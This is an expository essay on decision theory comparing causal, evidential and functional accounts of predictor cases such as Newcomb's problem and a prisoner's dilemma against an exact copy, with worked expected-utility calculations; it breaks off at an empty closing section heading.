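# Cooperating with a Predictor: What a Self-Interested Agent Gains on Causal, Evidential and Functional Accounts

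## What a predictor is, and three ways to value a choice

In decision theory, a predictor is a person or process whose forecast of an agent's choice affects what the agent receives. The predictor makes the forecast and acts on it before the agent chooses, so her choice can't alter the forecast or the predictor's action. Her choice may still give her strong evidence about both, since a good predictor will usually have foreseen it. Since Robert Nozick published the first discussion of such a case in 1969, philosophers have argued about whether that connection gives her any reason to choose one way rather than the other.

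On Friday an employer predicts whether an employee will stay late on Monday to clear out the storeroom. If he expects her to stay, he seals $500 in her envelope. If he expects her to go home, he seals the envelope empty. She gets the envelope on Monday night whatever she does, and staying late takes up her evening. The employer is a past predictor, meaning that he has made his prediction and acted on it before she chooses. To stay late is to cooperate, which here means taking an option that requires the chooser to give something up and that the other party rewards, or would have rewarded if he had foreseen it. The reliability of the prediction, p, is the probability that it matches the choice. If an agent thinks the employer is better at spotting the helpful than the unhelpful, there are two probabilities, which Lewis (1979) averages in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*.

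### How a prediction can be accurate

The employer might read her face. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he will not keep his promise, and his blush reveals this forecast of his own behavior to anyone looking.

An employer who had never met her could use statistics instead. Perhaps people with her job and length of service stay late seven times in ten. A forecast based on that rate can be right quite often, but it would be the same even if she reasoned quite differently from everyone else in the sample, because it doesn't depend on her own thinking.

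A predictor could also find someone very like the agent, put that person in the same position, and watch. Lewis regards simulation, in which the predictor places a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and sees what it does, as the prime example of a predictive process. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, provided that it matches the agent in the respects that bear on her decision. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice. Most people are poor replicas of one another, but Lewis points out that even a poor replica may have some predictive power. Copying an agent and simulating her therefore differ mainly in how much of her the predictor has reproduced.

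Lewis also requires less of a prediction than the word suggests. Nobody has to form a belief about the agent, since a machine could fill the envelope. The process doesn't have to come before the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. A prediction completed before the choice is the most obvious case that meets this condition.

### Two formulas

An act is an option the agent can take at will. A state is a way the rest of the world might be, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and credence is her degree of belief in something, from 0 to 1. An expectation is an average weighted by credence. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* introduces expectation with the example of how many hits a baseball player will have in tonight's game. Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over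 the utilities of outcomes.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have had more fun if she doesn't study. She overlooks that studying changes her chances of passing. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she hasn't, while failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she hasn't. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

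Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probability of everything the act cannot influence. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out several versions, of which Lewis's is the most convenient here:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summed over every K

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is her credence in that account, and V(A and K) is how much she values doing A if the account is true.

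Suppose that the student's figures reflect only the effect of studying, and that studying never makes anyone fail. There are then three hypotheses: she would pass whatever she did (credence 0.2), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), or she would fail regardless (0.1). Studying gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying gets 0.2 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.6, as before. The hypotheses now include the effect of studying on the result, so the weights can stay the same for both acts.

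Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act on whose performance she should expect the best outcome. Its formula differs in one place:

V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(A and K), summed over every K

P(K given A) is her credence in K on the condition that she does A, which is P(K and A) divided by P(A). If the student's decision to study gives her no evidence about which of the three hypotheses is true, P(K given A) equals P(K) and the two theories agree. They can disagree only when an act is evidence about something it does not influence.

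Dividing by P(A) makes sense only if the agent has some credence above zero that she will do A, but the philosopher Isaac Levi held that nobody has credences about her own acts while deliberating about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports James Joyce's answer, that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign probabilities to anything, including her own acts, though only EDT has to rely on them. On the other hand, EDT doesn't need a notion of cause, which some philosophers consider a large advantage.

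### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a rule that they think improves on both causal and evidential decision theory. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or accurately models it. She asks which output would have the best effects, whereas a follower of causal decision theory asks which physical act would.

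Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, so will the other, although neither affects the other. Suppose the employer made his forecast on Friday by working through an accurate model of the employee's reasoning. His model and her reasoning are then like the two calculators. When she considers, on Monday, what would happen if she concluded that she should stay late, she must suppose that his model reached the same conclusion on Friday, and so that the envelope contains $500. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They distinguish it from mere correlation. Two calculators might both happen to be pink, but if the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

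This is why the kind of prediction matters. Under CDT, it makes no difference how the employer made his forecast, as long as the employee can't now affect it. Under EDT, all that matters is how strongly her choice, together with everything else she knows, indicates what he forecast. Under FDT, it matters whether his reasoning included any counterpart of hers. A simulation of her reasoning clearly does. A forecast from statistics about other people looks much more like the colour of the calculators, and if nothing in it tracks how she reasons, she should treat the envelope as fixed under FDT, just as under CDT. The blush is harder to place because it depends on how far the agent's forecast of herself already follows her later reasoning.

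Unlike EDT and CDT, FDT also needs an account of what would follow if a procedure had a different output. EDT requires only credences. CDT also requires some view of what causes what, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with a compelling account of how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. No comparable account exists for procedures. A procedure that yields "stay" from a given input does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so asking what would have followed if it had yielded "go home" means asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such an account the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula takes a map of the dependencies as given.

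They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if some unproved conjecture were false. This shows that people can reason this way when they don't yet know the answer, but not that there is one correct way to draw the map when a predictor has modelled an agent only roughly. In those cases, the advice depends on how someone draws it.

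### An example without a predictor

EDT and CDT can disagree about ordinary choices. *Egan and Agents* quotes an example from the philosopher Huw Price, in which researchers discover that migraine is caused by a bodily state that precedes it, not by chocolate. The same state also causes an earlier tendency to eat chocolate. Should someone who dreads migraine but loves chocolate give it up?

The pleasure of the chocolate is worth 1 and a migraine is worth −10. These values come from a parallel example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer.

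| | Migraine on the way | No migraine on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the chocolate | −9 | 1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

EDT uses her credence that a migraine is on the way given each act, which is 0.8 if she eats and 0.2 if she abstains. Eating has an expected value of −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and abstaining −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so she should abstain. CDT uses the same credence for both acts, because eating has no influence on whether a migraine is coming. If that credence is 0.5, eating has an expected value of −4 and abstaining −5. Eating is better by 1 whether or not a migraine is coming, so the gap is the same at any credence, and she should eat. FDT can differ from CDT only if the situation includes a copy or a model of the agent. Her bodily state neither runs her decision procedure nor models it, so she has no reason to imagine it changing with her decision, and FDT gives the same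 answer as CDT.

The two results measure two different things. The causal benefit of an act is the expected gain to the agent that the act brings about, with everything outside its influence held fixed:

causal benefit of A over B = Σ P(K) × [V(A and K) − V(B and K)]

The evidential benefit is the difference between what she should expect given one act and what she should expect given the other:

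evidential benefit of A over B = Σ P(K given A) × V(A and K) − Σ P(K given B) × V(B and K)

Both benefits are differences between two acts, so the benefit of an act is defined only relative to an alternative. Eating the chocolate rather than abstaining has a causal benefit of 1 and an evidential benefit of −5. The evidential benefit is 1 for the pleasure minus 6 for the migraine, because her credence in a migraine is 0.6 higher if she eats and a migraine has a value of −10. She causes only the pleasure. In the office, the causal benefit of staying late is minus the value of an evening. The evidential benefit also includes $500 multiplied by the increase in her credence that the envelope is full if she stays.

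Most people would eat the chocolate, and defenders of EDT argue that their theory can recommend this too. The bodily state presumably works by giving her a craving. If she notices the craving, she already has the bad news and learns nothing more by eating. Her credence in a migraine is then the same whether she eats or abstains, so EDT recommends eating. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire she detects in herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that some agents do not know their own desires but still need advice, and that even when EDT reaches the right answer this way, it does so for the wrong reason.

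The defence can fail when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Simon Huttegger that reconciles the two theories by tracking how an agent's credences shift as she deliberates, but allows an exception for this case. An employer who has run a good simulation of the employee is such a predictor. Even after she inspects her own inclinations on Monday morning, her final choice may still tell her something new about what he forecast. A craving for chocolate is a fairly weak reason to think that EDT and CDT really conflict, and a well-informed predictor is a much stronger one.

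### The word "if"

The probabilities are subjective on every side of this dispute, so it is misleading to describe it as one between a causal view, concerned with what acts really do, and a subjective view, concerned with what the agent should expect for herself given that she is someone who does them. In each version of CDT that Gallow reviews, P is the agent's own credence function. An agent who follows CDT therefore chooses according to her own beliefs about what causes what, even if those beliefs are badly wrong.

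The theories differ in how they read "the probability of this state if I do that". EDT reads the "if" indicatively, so the agent adds the act to what she believes and asks what else must then be true. CDT reads it subjunctively, so she asks what would happen if she did the act. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she in fact picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, and perhaps someone nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. If she were to pick up the $1, with things as they are, she would just be $99 worse off. Fusco makes the same point in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* about people who see therapists. They are more likely than others to be anxious, but someone deciding whether to go should not be any more confident that she would be anxious if she went, because going does not cause anxiety.

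Yudkowsky and Soares write a single formula for expected utility and treat EDT, CDT and FDT as three readings of the "if" in it. FDT's reading is subjunctive, like CDT's, but it supposes that a procedure has a certain output, not that the body makes a certain movement.

Philosophers disagree about whether "causal" is the right name for causal decision theory (CDT). Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory built on conditionals about what would happen if the agent acted is different from CDT, and better. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT meant such a theory all along, and quotes them at length as evidence.

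The phrase "given that she is one who does it" is ambiguous in the same way. Under EDT, her being a chocolate-eater is evidence about her, to be combined with everything else she knows, and it is bad news. The phrase covers less under FDT, only what follows from her decision procedure choosing the chocolate, and a migraine does not follow from that. So two people can both claim to value an act by what an agent should expect for herself as the kind of person who does it, and still give opposite advice about the chocolate.

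### What self-interest adds

The utilities in these formulas can measure anyone's good. From here on, an agent is self-interested if she gives weight only to how her own life or payoff goes. Her self-interest concerns what she values and leaves open how she should evaluate her acts. Suppose that the employee intends to give any money in the envelope to a children's hospital, and that she would spend the evening volunteering there if she left on time. Her motives are now entirely altruistic, but she still has to decide whether to count the good news about the envelope or only what staying late would cause. A selfish person can likewise follow any of the three theories without becoming less selfish. Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote on this, found that causal and evidential theories share the same core account of valuing. They differ about the standpoint from which to assess an act.

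According to Parfit's Self-interest Theory, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is that her life go as well as possible for her. The theory holds that she has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself, and that when she is unsure of the effects but has beliefs about their probabilities, it is rational to do what brings her the greatest expected benefit. Parfit notes that such a person need not be selfish in the ordinary sense, since much of her happiness may come from the happiness of people she loves.

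To calculate expected benefit, Parfit multiplies each possible benefit or loss by the chance that the act will *produce* it. He states this causal rule as part of the Self-interest Theory, but someone whose only ultimate aim is for her own life to go well need not accept it. She could instead weigh each possible benefit or loss by its probability given that she does the act, as EDT does, or by its probability on the supposition that her procedure yields that act, as FDT does. She would care about the same things as Parfit's self-interested agent, but on Monday evening she might stay late when that agent went home.

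## Newcomb's problem, where the boxes are already filled

The employee with the envelope faces a small version of Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, an agent has two boxes before her, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what he forecast.

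Philosophers call the two options one-boxing and two-boxing. One-boxing is the cooperative option, since the agent gives up a visible $1,000 and the predictor rewards people he expects to one-box.

The problem is named after William Newcomb, a physicist in California. Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick called it the most consequential party he had ever attended. He wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article, and the *Journal of Philosophy* called what followed "Newcombmania". Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes but was never quite satisfied, and *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) records that he returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993. To close an obvious loophole, he also specified that the predictor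 leaves the opaque box empty if he foresees that the agent will toss a coin to decide.

### The two calculations

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she values money in proportion to its amount, and that the predictor is equally good at spotting one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

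V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000

At p = 0.99, one box is worth $990,000 and both boxes are worth $11,000. The difference, $979,000, is the evidential benefit of one-boxing. In general, this benefit is (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars, which is positive whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be very slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

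EDT favours one-boxing whenever the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so the predictor doesn't have to be good at spotting one-boxers. If he leaves the million for only 3% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $30,000 and two-boxing has one of $11,000, so EDT still favours one-boxing.

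CDT uses a single credence, c, that the opaque box is full, whichever act she is considering:

U(one box) = c × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = c × 1,001,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000 = c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The value of c doesn't affect the comparison. Spencer and Wells prove in a footnote to *Why Take Both Boxes?* that taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever she believes about the opaque box. The causal benefit of one-boxing is therefore minus $1,000.

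A follower of CDT is no more optimistic about her winnings from taking both boxes than a follower of EDT would be. If she is sure that she will take both boxes and p is 0.99, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.01. She therefore expects to leave with $11,000, which is also the expected amount for a two-boxer under EDT. The theories differ on how much she would expect to leave with if she took one box, which is $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT.

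Under FDT, the answer depends on how the predictor works, as it did with the envelope. If he ran an accurate model of her reasoning, her figures are the same as under EDT, and she should take one box. If nothing in his method tracks her reasoning, she should take both boxes, as under CDT.

### The dominance argument

Two-boxers can make their case without the calculation. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. One option dominates another when it leads to a better outcome in every state, and it seems absurd to pick a dominated option. In 1974 the philosopher George Schlesinger argued for taking both boxes by imagining a friend of the chooser who can see into the opaque box. The friend wants her to take both whether the box is full or empty, so she knows what he would advise without having to ask.

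Dominance can't be right as it stands, though, because it would also imply that the student shouldn't study for her exam. In a similar case from Spencer and Wells, an extortionist will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether she comes back to an intact windshield or a broken one, she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid, yet she should obviously pay.

The usual repair counts only states the agent knows she cannot influence. Spencer and Wells call the repaired principle causal dominance. It allows the moviegoer to pay, because she influences the state of her windshield. It still requires the agent in Newcomb's problem to take both boxes, because she has no influence over what the predictor did yesterday.

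Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first printed in 1978, support looking at the choice this way by arguing that it is rational for someone weighing a major decision to ask what would happen if she performed each act. The agent should therefore consider the conditional "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". Since taking one box can't put the million there, she should believe this exactly as strongly as she believes that the million is there already. The same goes for "if I were to take both boxes, the million would be there". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker had suggested using such conditionals in a 1972 letter to Lewis. Gibbard and Harper distinguish two measures of an act. V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how effective the act would be in getting the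 agent what she wants. They argue that U is the genuine expected utility.

One might object that the conditionals sound wrong. If the predictor is practically never mistaken, it seems natural to say "if I were to take both boxes, he would have foreseen it". English does allow this kind of backward reasoning. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep. It is true that if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. But the paper doesn't rest its case on English usage, and allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate whatever conditional they like. It objects that two-boxing then serves only the aim of getting more than one would have got by one-boxing. This seems fair. Gibbard and Harper can fix the meaning of "if" so that U favours taking both boxes, but that doesn't show that an agent who wants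 to be rich should care about U rather than V.

Two-boxers also disagree about dominance. Spencer and Wells take both boxes but think that causal dominance is false. They imagine a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, who offers an agent a choice between two opaque boxes, A and B, and an envelope containing $40. If he predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells hold that the agent should take the envelope. CDT never recommends it, because the boxes hold $100 between them, so at least one must have an expected value of $50 or more.

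They conclude that an agent can rationally pass up the option with the highest causal expected value, and they turn such cases into counterexamples to causal dominance. In its place, they appeal to a link between rational choice, guidance and an option's actual value, meaning the value of what would in fact result from choosing it. Someone facing the Frustrater knows that one of the boxes holds more than the envelope but can't tell which, so this knowledge gives little guidance. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can tell that taking both boxes would pay more.

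Making the predictor infallible (p = 1) raises the evidential benefit of one-boxing to $999,000 but leaves the causal benefit at minus $1,000. Some philosophers think infallibility strengthens the case for one-boxing, because the choice is then simply between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Howard Sobel's reply that a one-boxer who gets her million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

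### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already argued that a good enough predictor who wants to reward irrationality can do so, and that such rewards are no guide to what is rational. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, so that nobody thinks the irrational choice causes the money to be there.

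Lewis hoped everyone could accept this moral, that a predictor could reward irrationality whatever rationality turns out to be. To his regret, he found that followers of EDT can consistently deny it. Suppose the predictor leaves a million only for people who he predicts will make the choice that EDT counts as irrational, and he convinces the agent that he is good at this. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the million goes to predicted one-boxers. The agent should then expect a million if she takes one box, which makes one-boxing rational under EDT. If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational. If neither choice is irrational, he never leaves a million, and the extra $1,000 makes two-boxing better, so one-boxing is irrational. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor could exist.

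A follower of EDT can therefore never foresee that the choice she considers rational will go with poverty and the one she considers irrational with riches. She can keep treating the one-boxers' wealth as a sign of their good sense while Lewis keeps denying that it is, which he calls a standoff.

The concession is smaller than it looks, because EDT tells an agent to choose the act given which she should expect to do best, so naturally she can't expect to do worse by obeying. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells makes a related complaint about a simple form of the taunt. This form assumes that the rational option is the one with the higher expected return. If "expected return" means the average return for people who choose the option, the taunt assumes that EDT is correct.

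Wells thinks one-boxers would do better to present the argument as an inference to the best explanation. In the example, Eva follows EDT and Casey follows CDT. Each faces Newcomb's problem every month, with no memory of earlier rounds. Eva usually makes $1,000,000 a month and Casey usually makes $1,000. One-boxers say the best explanation of this difference is that Eva chooses rationally and Casey doesn't.

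Wells compares this with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer replaces the predictor. He put the million in the opaque box if he judged that the person had blue eyes. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue becomes vastly richer than Green because he has better opportunities, even though he throws away $1,000 a month. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might similarly work from a brain scan and leave the million for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. In that case, Eva has usually had the chance to win a million and Casey usually hasn't. Wells concludes that this difference in opportunity, not the quality of their decisions, explains why Eva is richer.

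The comparison with eye colour is imperfect. Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so his choice gives him no evidence about the opaque box, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes, as Wells points out. Eva doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is evidence about it. Adopting a decision theory doesn't give anyone blue eyes, but a tendency to reason as Eva does could well be what the scan detects. A follower of CDT would say this changes nothing, because the scan was over before Eva chose and its result is part of her circumstances. A follower of FDT would say that if the scan amounts to a model of Eva's reasoning, her opportunities depended on how she decides. Wells's reply works against one-boxers who think that being rich is enough to show that someone chose well, but against FDT it relies on the assumption that whatever was settled in the past must count as luck.

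Wells thinks wealth is sometimes relevant. When everyone has the same opportunities, the people who choose better should end up richer, and he builds a case in which this counts against EDT. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, she gains $1,000 by taking it for free and loses $2,000 by buying it.

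Wells then adds a predictor and a light. If the box contains the check and the predictor expected her to take it for free, he turned the light on. If it contains the invoice and he expected her to buy, he turned the light off. In the other two cases he tossed a coin to decide. She can look at the light before choosing, or she can pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfectly reliable, EDT gives these values once she has looked:

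| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

With the light on, buying is a sure sign that the box contains the check, because an invoice together with a forecast of buying would have left the light off. With the light off, taking the box for free is a sure sign of the invoice. So if Eva looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. She would rather pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free, which reduces her average loss to $1,000. Casey looks at the light but takes the box for free regardless. He gains $1,000 a month on average, although the same fair coin filled his box and Eva's.

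This is a better argument than the original taunt, because it doesn't depend on one agent having had more to win. More exactly, it counts against using EDT afresh at each step. Before looking at the light, Eva too would like to look and then take the box for free. She pays the fee because she foresees that she won't stick to that plan.

### Could EDT recommend both boxes?

Some defenders of EDT don't want to defend one-boxing. They extend the tickle defence from the chocolate example to Newcomb's problem, and argue that an agent who follows EDT will also take both boxes if she knows her own mind well enough.

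An agent facing a predictor has no craving to notice, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute: her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. Whatever enables the predictor to forecast a rational agent's choice can affect that choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, and the evidential benefit of one-boxing falls to minus $1,000, the same as the causal benefit.

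Eells assumed that deliberation would get her that far, but Brian Skyrms showed that it might not. In his model, she starts out unsure what she will do and grows more confident of whichever act currently has the higher expected value. Her choice is strong evidence about the box while she is undecided, but stops being evidence as she becomes certain of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, one-boxing looks much better, so she leans towards it. As she does, the difference between her two credences about the box shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the two options are worth the same and she has no reason to lean further. She ends up almost sure, but not certain, that she will take one box. She ends up close to certain that she will take both boxes only if she starts out that way. EDT and CDT therefore still recommend different acts.

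Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Skyrms ends the agent's deliberation too soon. Her two options can seem equally good while her choice is still evidence about the box, and as long as it is, she may learn more about herself by thinking further. In his model, her credences about her choice and about the box keep moving together while she deliberates, however sure she is of what she will do. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she reverses direction when the difference drops below 0.001, and she always finishes certain that she will take both. In one version of the model, she also finishes certain that the opaque box is empty.

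The result can still fail when the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. An agent who still regards her choice as evidence after full reflection must believe that something besides her beliefs, her desires and her standard of choice influences what she does. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with integrity. This isn't irrational, but he considers it peculiar. He answers the objection that such people need advice too by saying that we should compare two theories at their best.

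The disagreement depends partly on what "reliable" means. A predictor who foresees that careful deliberators will take both boxes can leave the opaque box empty for all of them and be right every time. This perfect record gives the agent no reason to think that the opaque box would be full if she surprised herself and took only that one. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor must also be right about people who take one box, however hard they have thought about it. An agent who believes that he is, and that this applies to her, has the kind of evidence that Huttegger's model gradually removes. So the tickle defence shows that EDT sometimes recommends taking both boxes, even when the predictor is very accurate, but it doesn't show that EDT recommends this in the standard problem.

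### A predictor with something at stake

In most discussions the predictor has no preferences, but *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) treats him as a player in a game who wants his prediction to be right and loses something if it is wrong. The predictor first decides whether to put the million in the opaque box, and the agent then chooses without seeing what he did. She has some credence, q, that he can observe her choice and change the contents afterwards, which is separate from his reliability as a predictor.

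Weber solves the game by working backwards from the end. If the predictor gets to revise, which happens with probability q, he will make the contents match her choice. Let x be the amount he put in at first. Taking one box is worth (1 − q) × x + q × 1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth 1,000 + (1 − q) × x. The term with x is the same in both, so she should take one box if q is at least 0.001. The predictor knows q, so he can work out what she will do and fill or empty the box correctly from the start. He is always right, even without a long record or insight into her character. She gets $1,000,000 if q is at least 0.001 and $1,000 if it is lower.

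Weber extends the model to agents who are not neutral about risk. The thresholds move, and if an agent likes risk and her q falls in a middle range, the predictor can no longer be sure of being right unless he relies on a threat he would have no interest in carrying out. Weber also considers a predictor who knows nothing about the agents he meets. If their values of q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, he could fill every box and still be right 99.9% of the time.

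Giving the predictor payoffs explains why he is accurate, but it gives the agent no new reason to take one box. Her reason comes from q, and it is causal, since taking one box might make him put the million in. The causal benefit of one-boxing is q × 1,000,000 − 1,000. When q is zero, he is a past predictor, one-boxing causes a loss of $1,000, and a follower of CDT takes both boxes. Weber calls this account a resolution of the paradox, but it resolves a similar problem in which the contents of the boxes may not be final. The two problems are close, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of affecting what is in the box is enough for CDT to permit one-boxing.

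### What people choose

Nozick reported in 1969 that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was, and that many thought the other half were just being silly. Professional philosophers were still divided in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one. Many of the others were undecided or gave another answer.

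Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, offered Princeton students the choice for real rewards, as a bonus problem after they had played games on a computer. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. The students could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that a program had analysed their earlier choices and had put the 250 points in Box B only if it predicted that they would take that box alone. They were also told that, so far, 92% of participants who took only Box B had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who took both.

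On those figures, Box B alone is worth 230 points under EDT and both boxes are worth 62.5, while under CDT both boxes are worth 20 points more than Box B alone. Most students (65%) took only Box B, and the other 35% took both. Shafir and Tversky doubted that the one-boxers believed they could affect what the program had already done. They suggested that people sometimes act as if they had such influence without believing it, and called this quasi-magical thinking.

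The result can't show that most of these students reasoned as EDT recommends. The stakes were much closer together than in Nozick's version. So by Weber's formula, a student who thought there was an 8% chance that the computer could still change Box B would have had sufficient causal reason to forgo the 20 points.

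## The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Two agents sit in separate rooms. They are exact copies of each other and see exactly the same things. They are deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and the same inputs always lead to the same act. They could be two runs of one computer program. Each agent can either keep $1,000 or send the other $1,000,000. They can't communicate, and each cares only about how much money she ends up with. Sending the million counts as cooperating, since it means giving up the $1,000.

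| What the agent receives | Her copy sends | Her copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| She sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She keeps | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, keeping the $1,000) whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who must decide separately whether to confess.

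### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The payoffs in the table are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "her copy sends" in place of "opaque box full". Lewis uses them to argue that a prisoner's dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems, one for each player.

In "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", David Lewis lists three facts about each player's position. She can take $1,000 or leave it. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. She gets the million if and only if the other player leaves his $1,000. The first two facts also hold in Newcomb's problem, but there the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicted that she would leave the $1,000.

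Lewis removes this difference with a broad notion of prediction, under which even a poor replica's choice can count as a prediction. The other player is such a replica, so each player's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. The condition "if and only if someone predicted that she would leave the $1,000" can therefore become "if and only if the other player leaves his".

The players don't have to be very alike for EDT and CDT to disagree. Let r be the value of the smaller sum divided by the value of the larger one. Lewis shows that EDT recommends cooperating when the average reliability of the replica is above (1 + r)/2. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for the predictor. Below that threshold, both theories recommend keeping the $1,000.

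With a perfect copy, two of the four outcomes in the table can't occur, and someone might object that this leaves no dilemma. But the theories still disagree if the copy matches the agent only nine times in ten, which makes all four outcomes possible, so their disagreement doesn't depend on ruling any of them out.

### What each theory recommends

Under CDT, the calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Keeping is worth $1,000 more than sending, however confident the agent is that her copy will send, so she should keep the $1,000. Her copy reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000.

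If she starts out 99% sure that her copy will keep, CDT values sending at $10,000. This would be a strange forecast, because any player who sends receives exactly $1,000,000. A follower of CDT can reply that the $10,000 is an average of what sending would get her in each of the situations she might already be in, not a forecast of what she will have if she sends.

Under EDT, her credence that the copy sends is 1 if she sends and 0 if she keeps. Sending is therefore worth $1,000,000 and keeping $1,000. The evidential benefit of cooperating is $999,000, while its causal benefit is minus $1,000. The tickle defence hardly applies here, because however much she learns about her own beliefs and desires, her copy has learned the same about its own. As long as she has any doubt about what she will do, she has the same doubt about the copy.

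FDT gives the same figures as EDT. In Newcomb's problem, that agreement depended on whether the predictor had modelled the agent's reasoning. The same question arises with an opponent who predicts her without resembling her, but an exact copy runs her decision procedure by definition. Both will therefore send or both will keep, depending on the procedure's output, so under FDT she should send.

### Selfish reasons to cooperate

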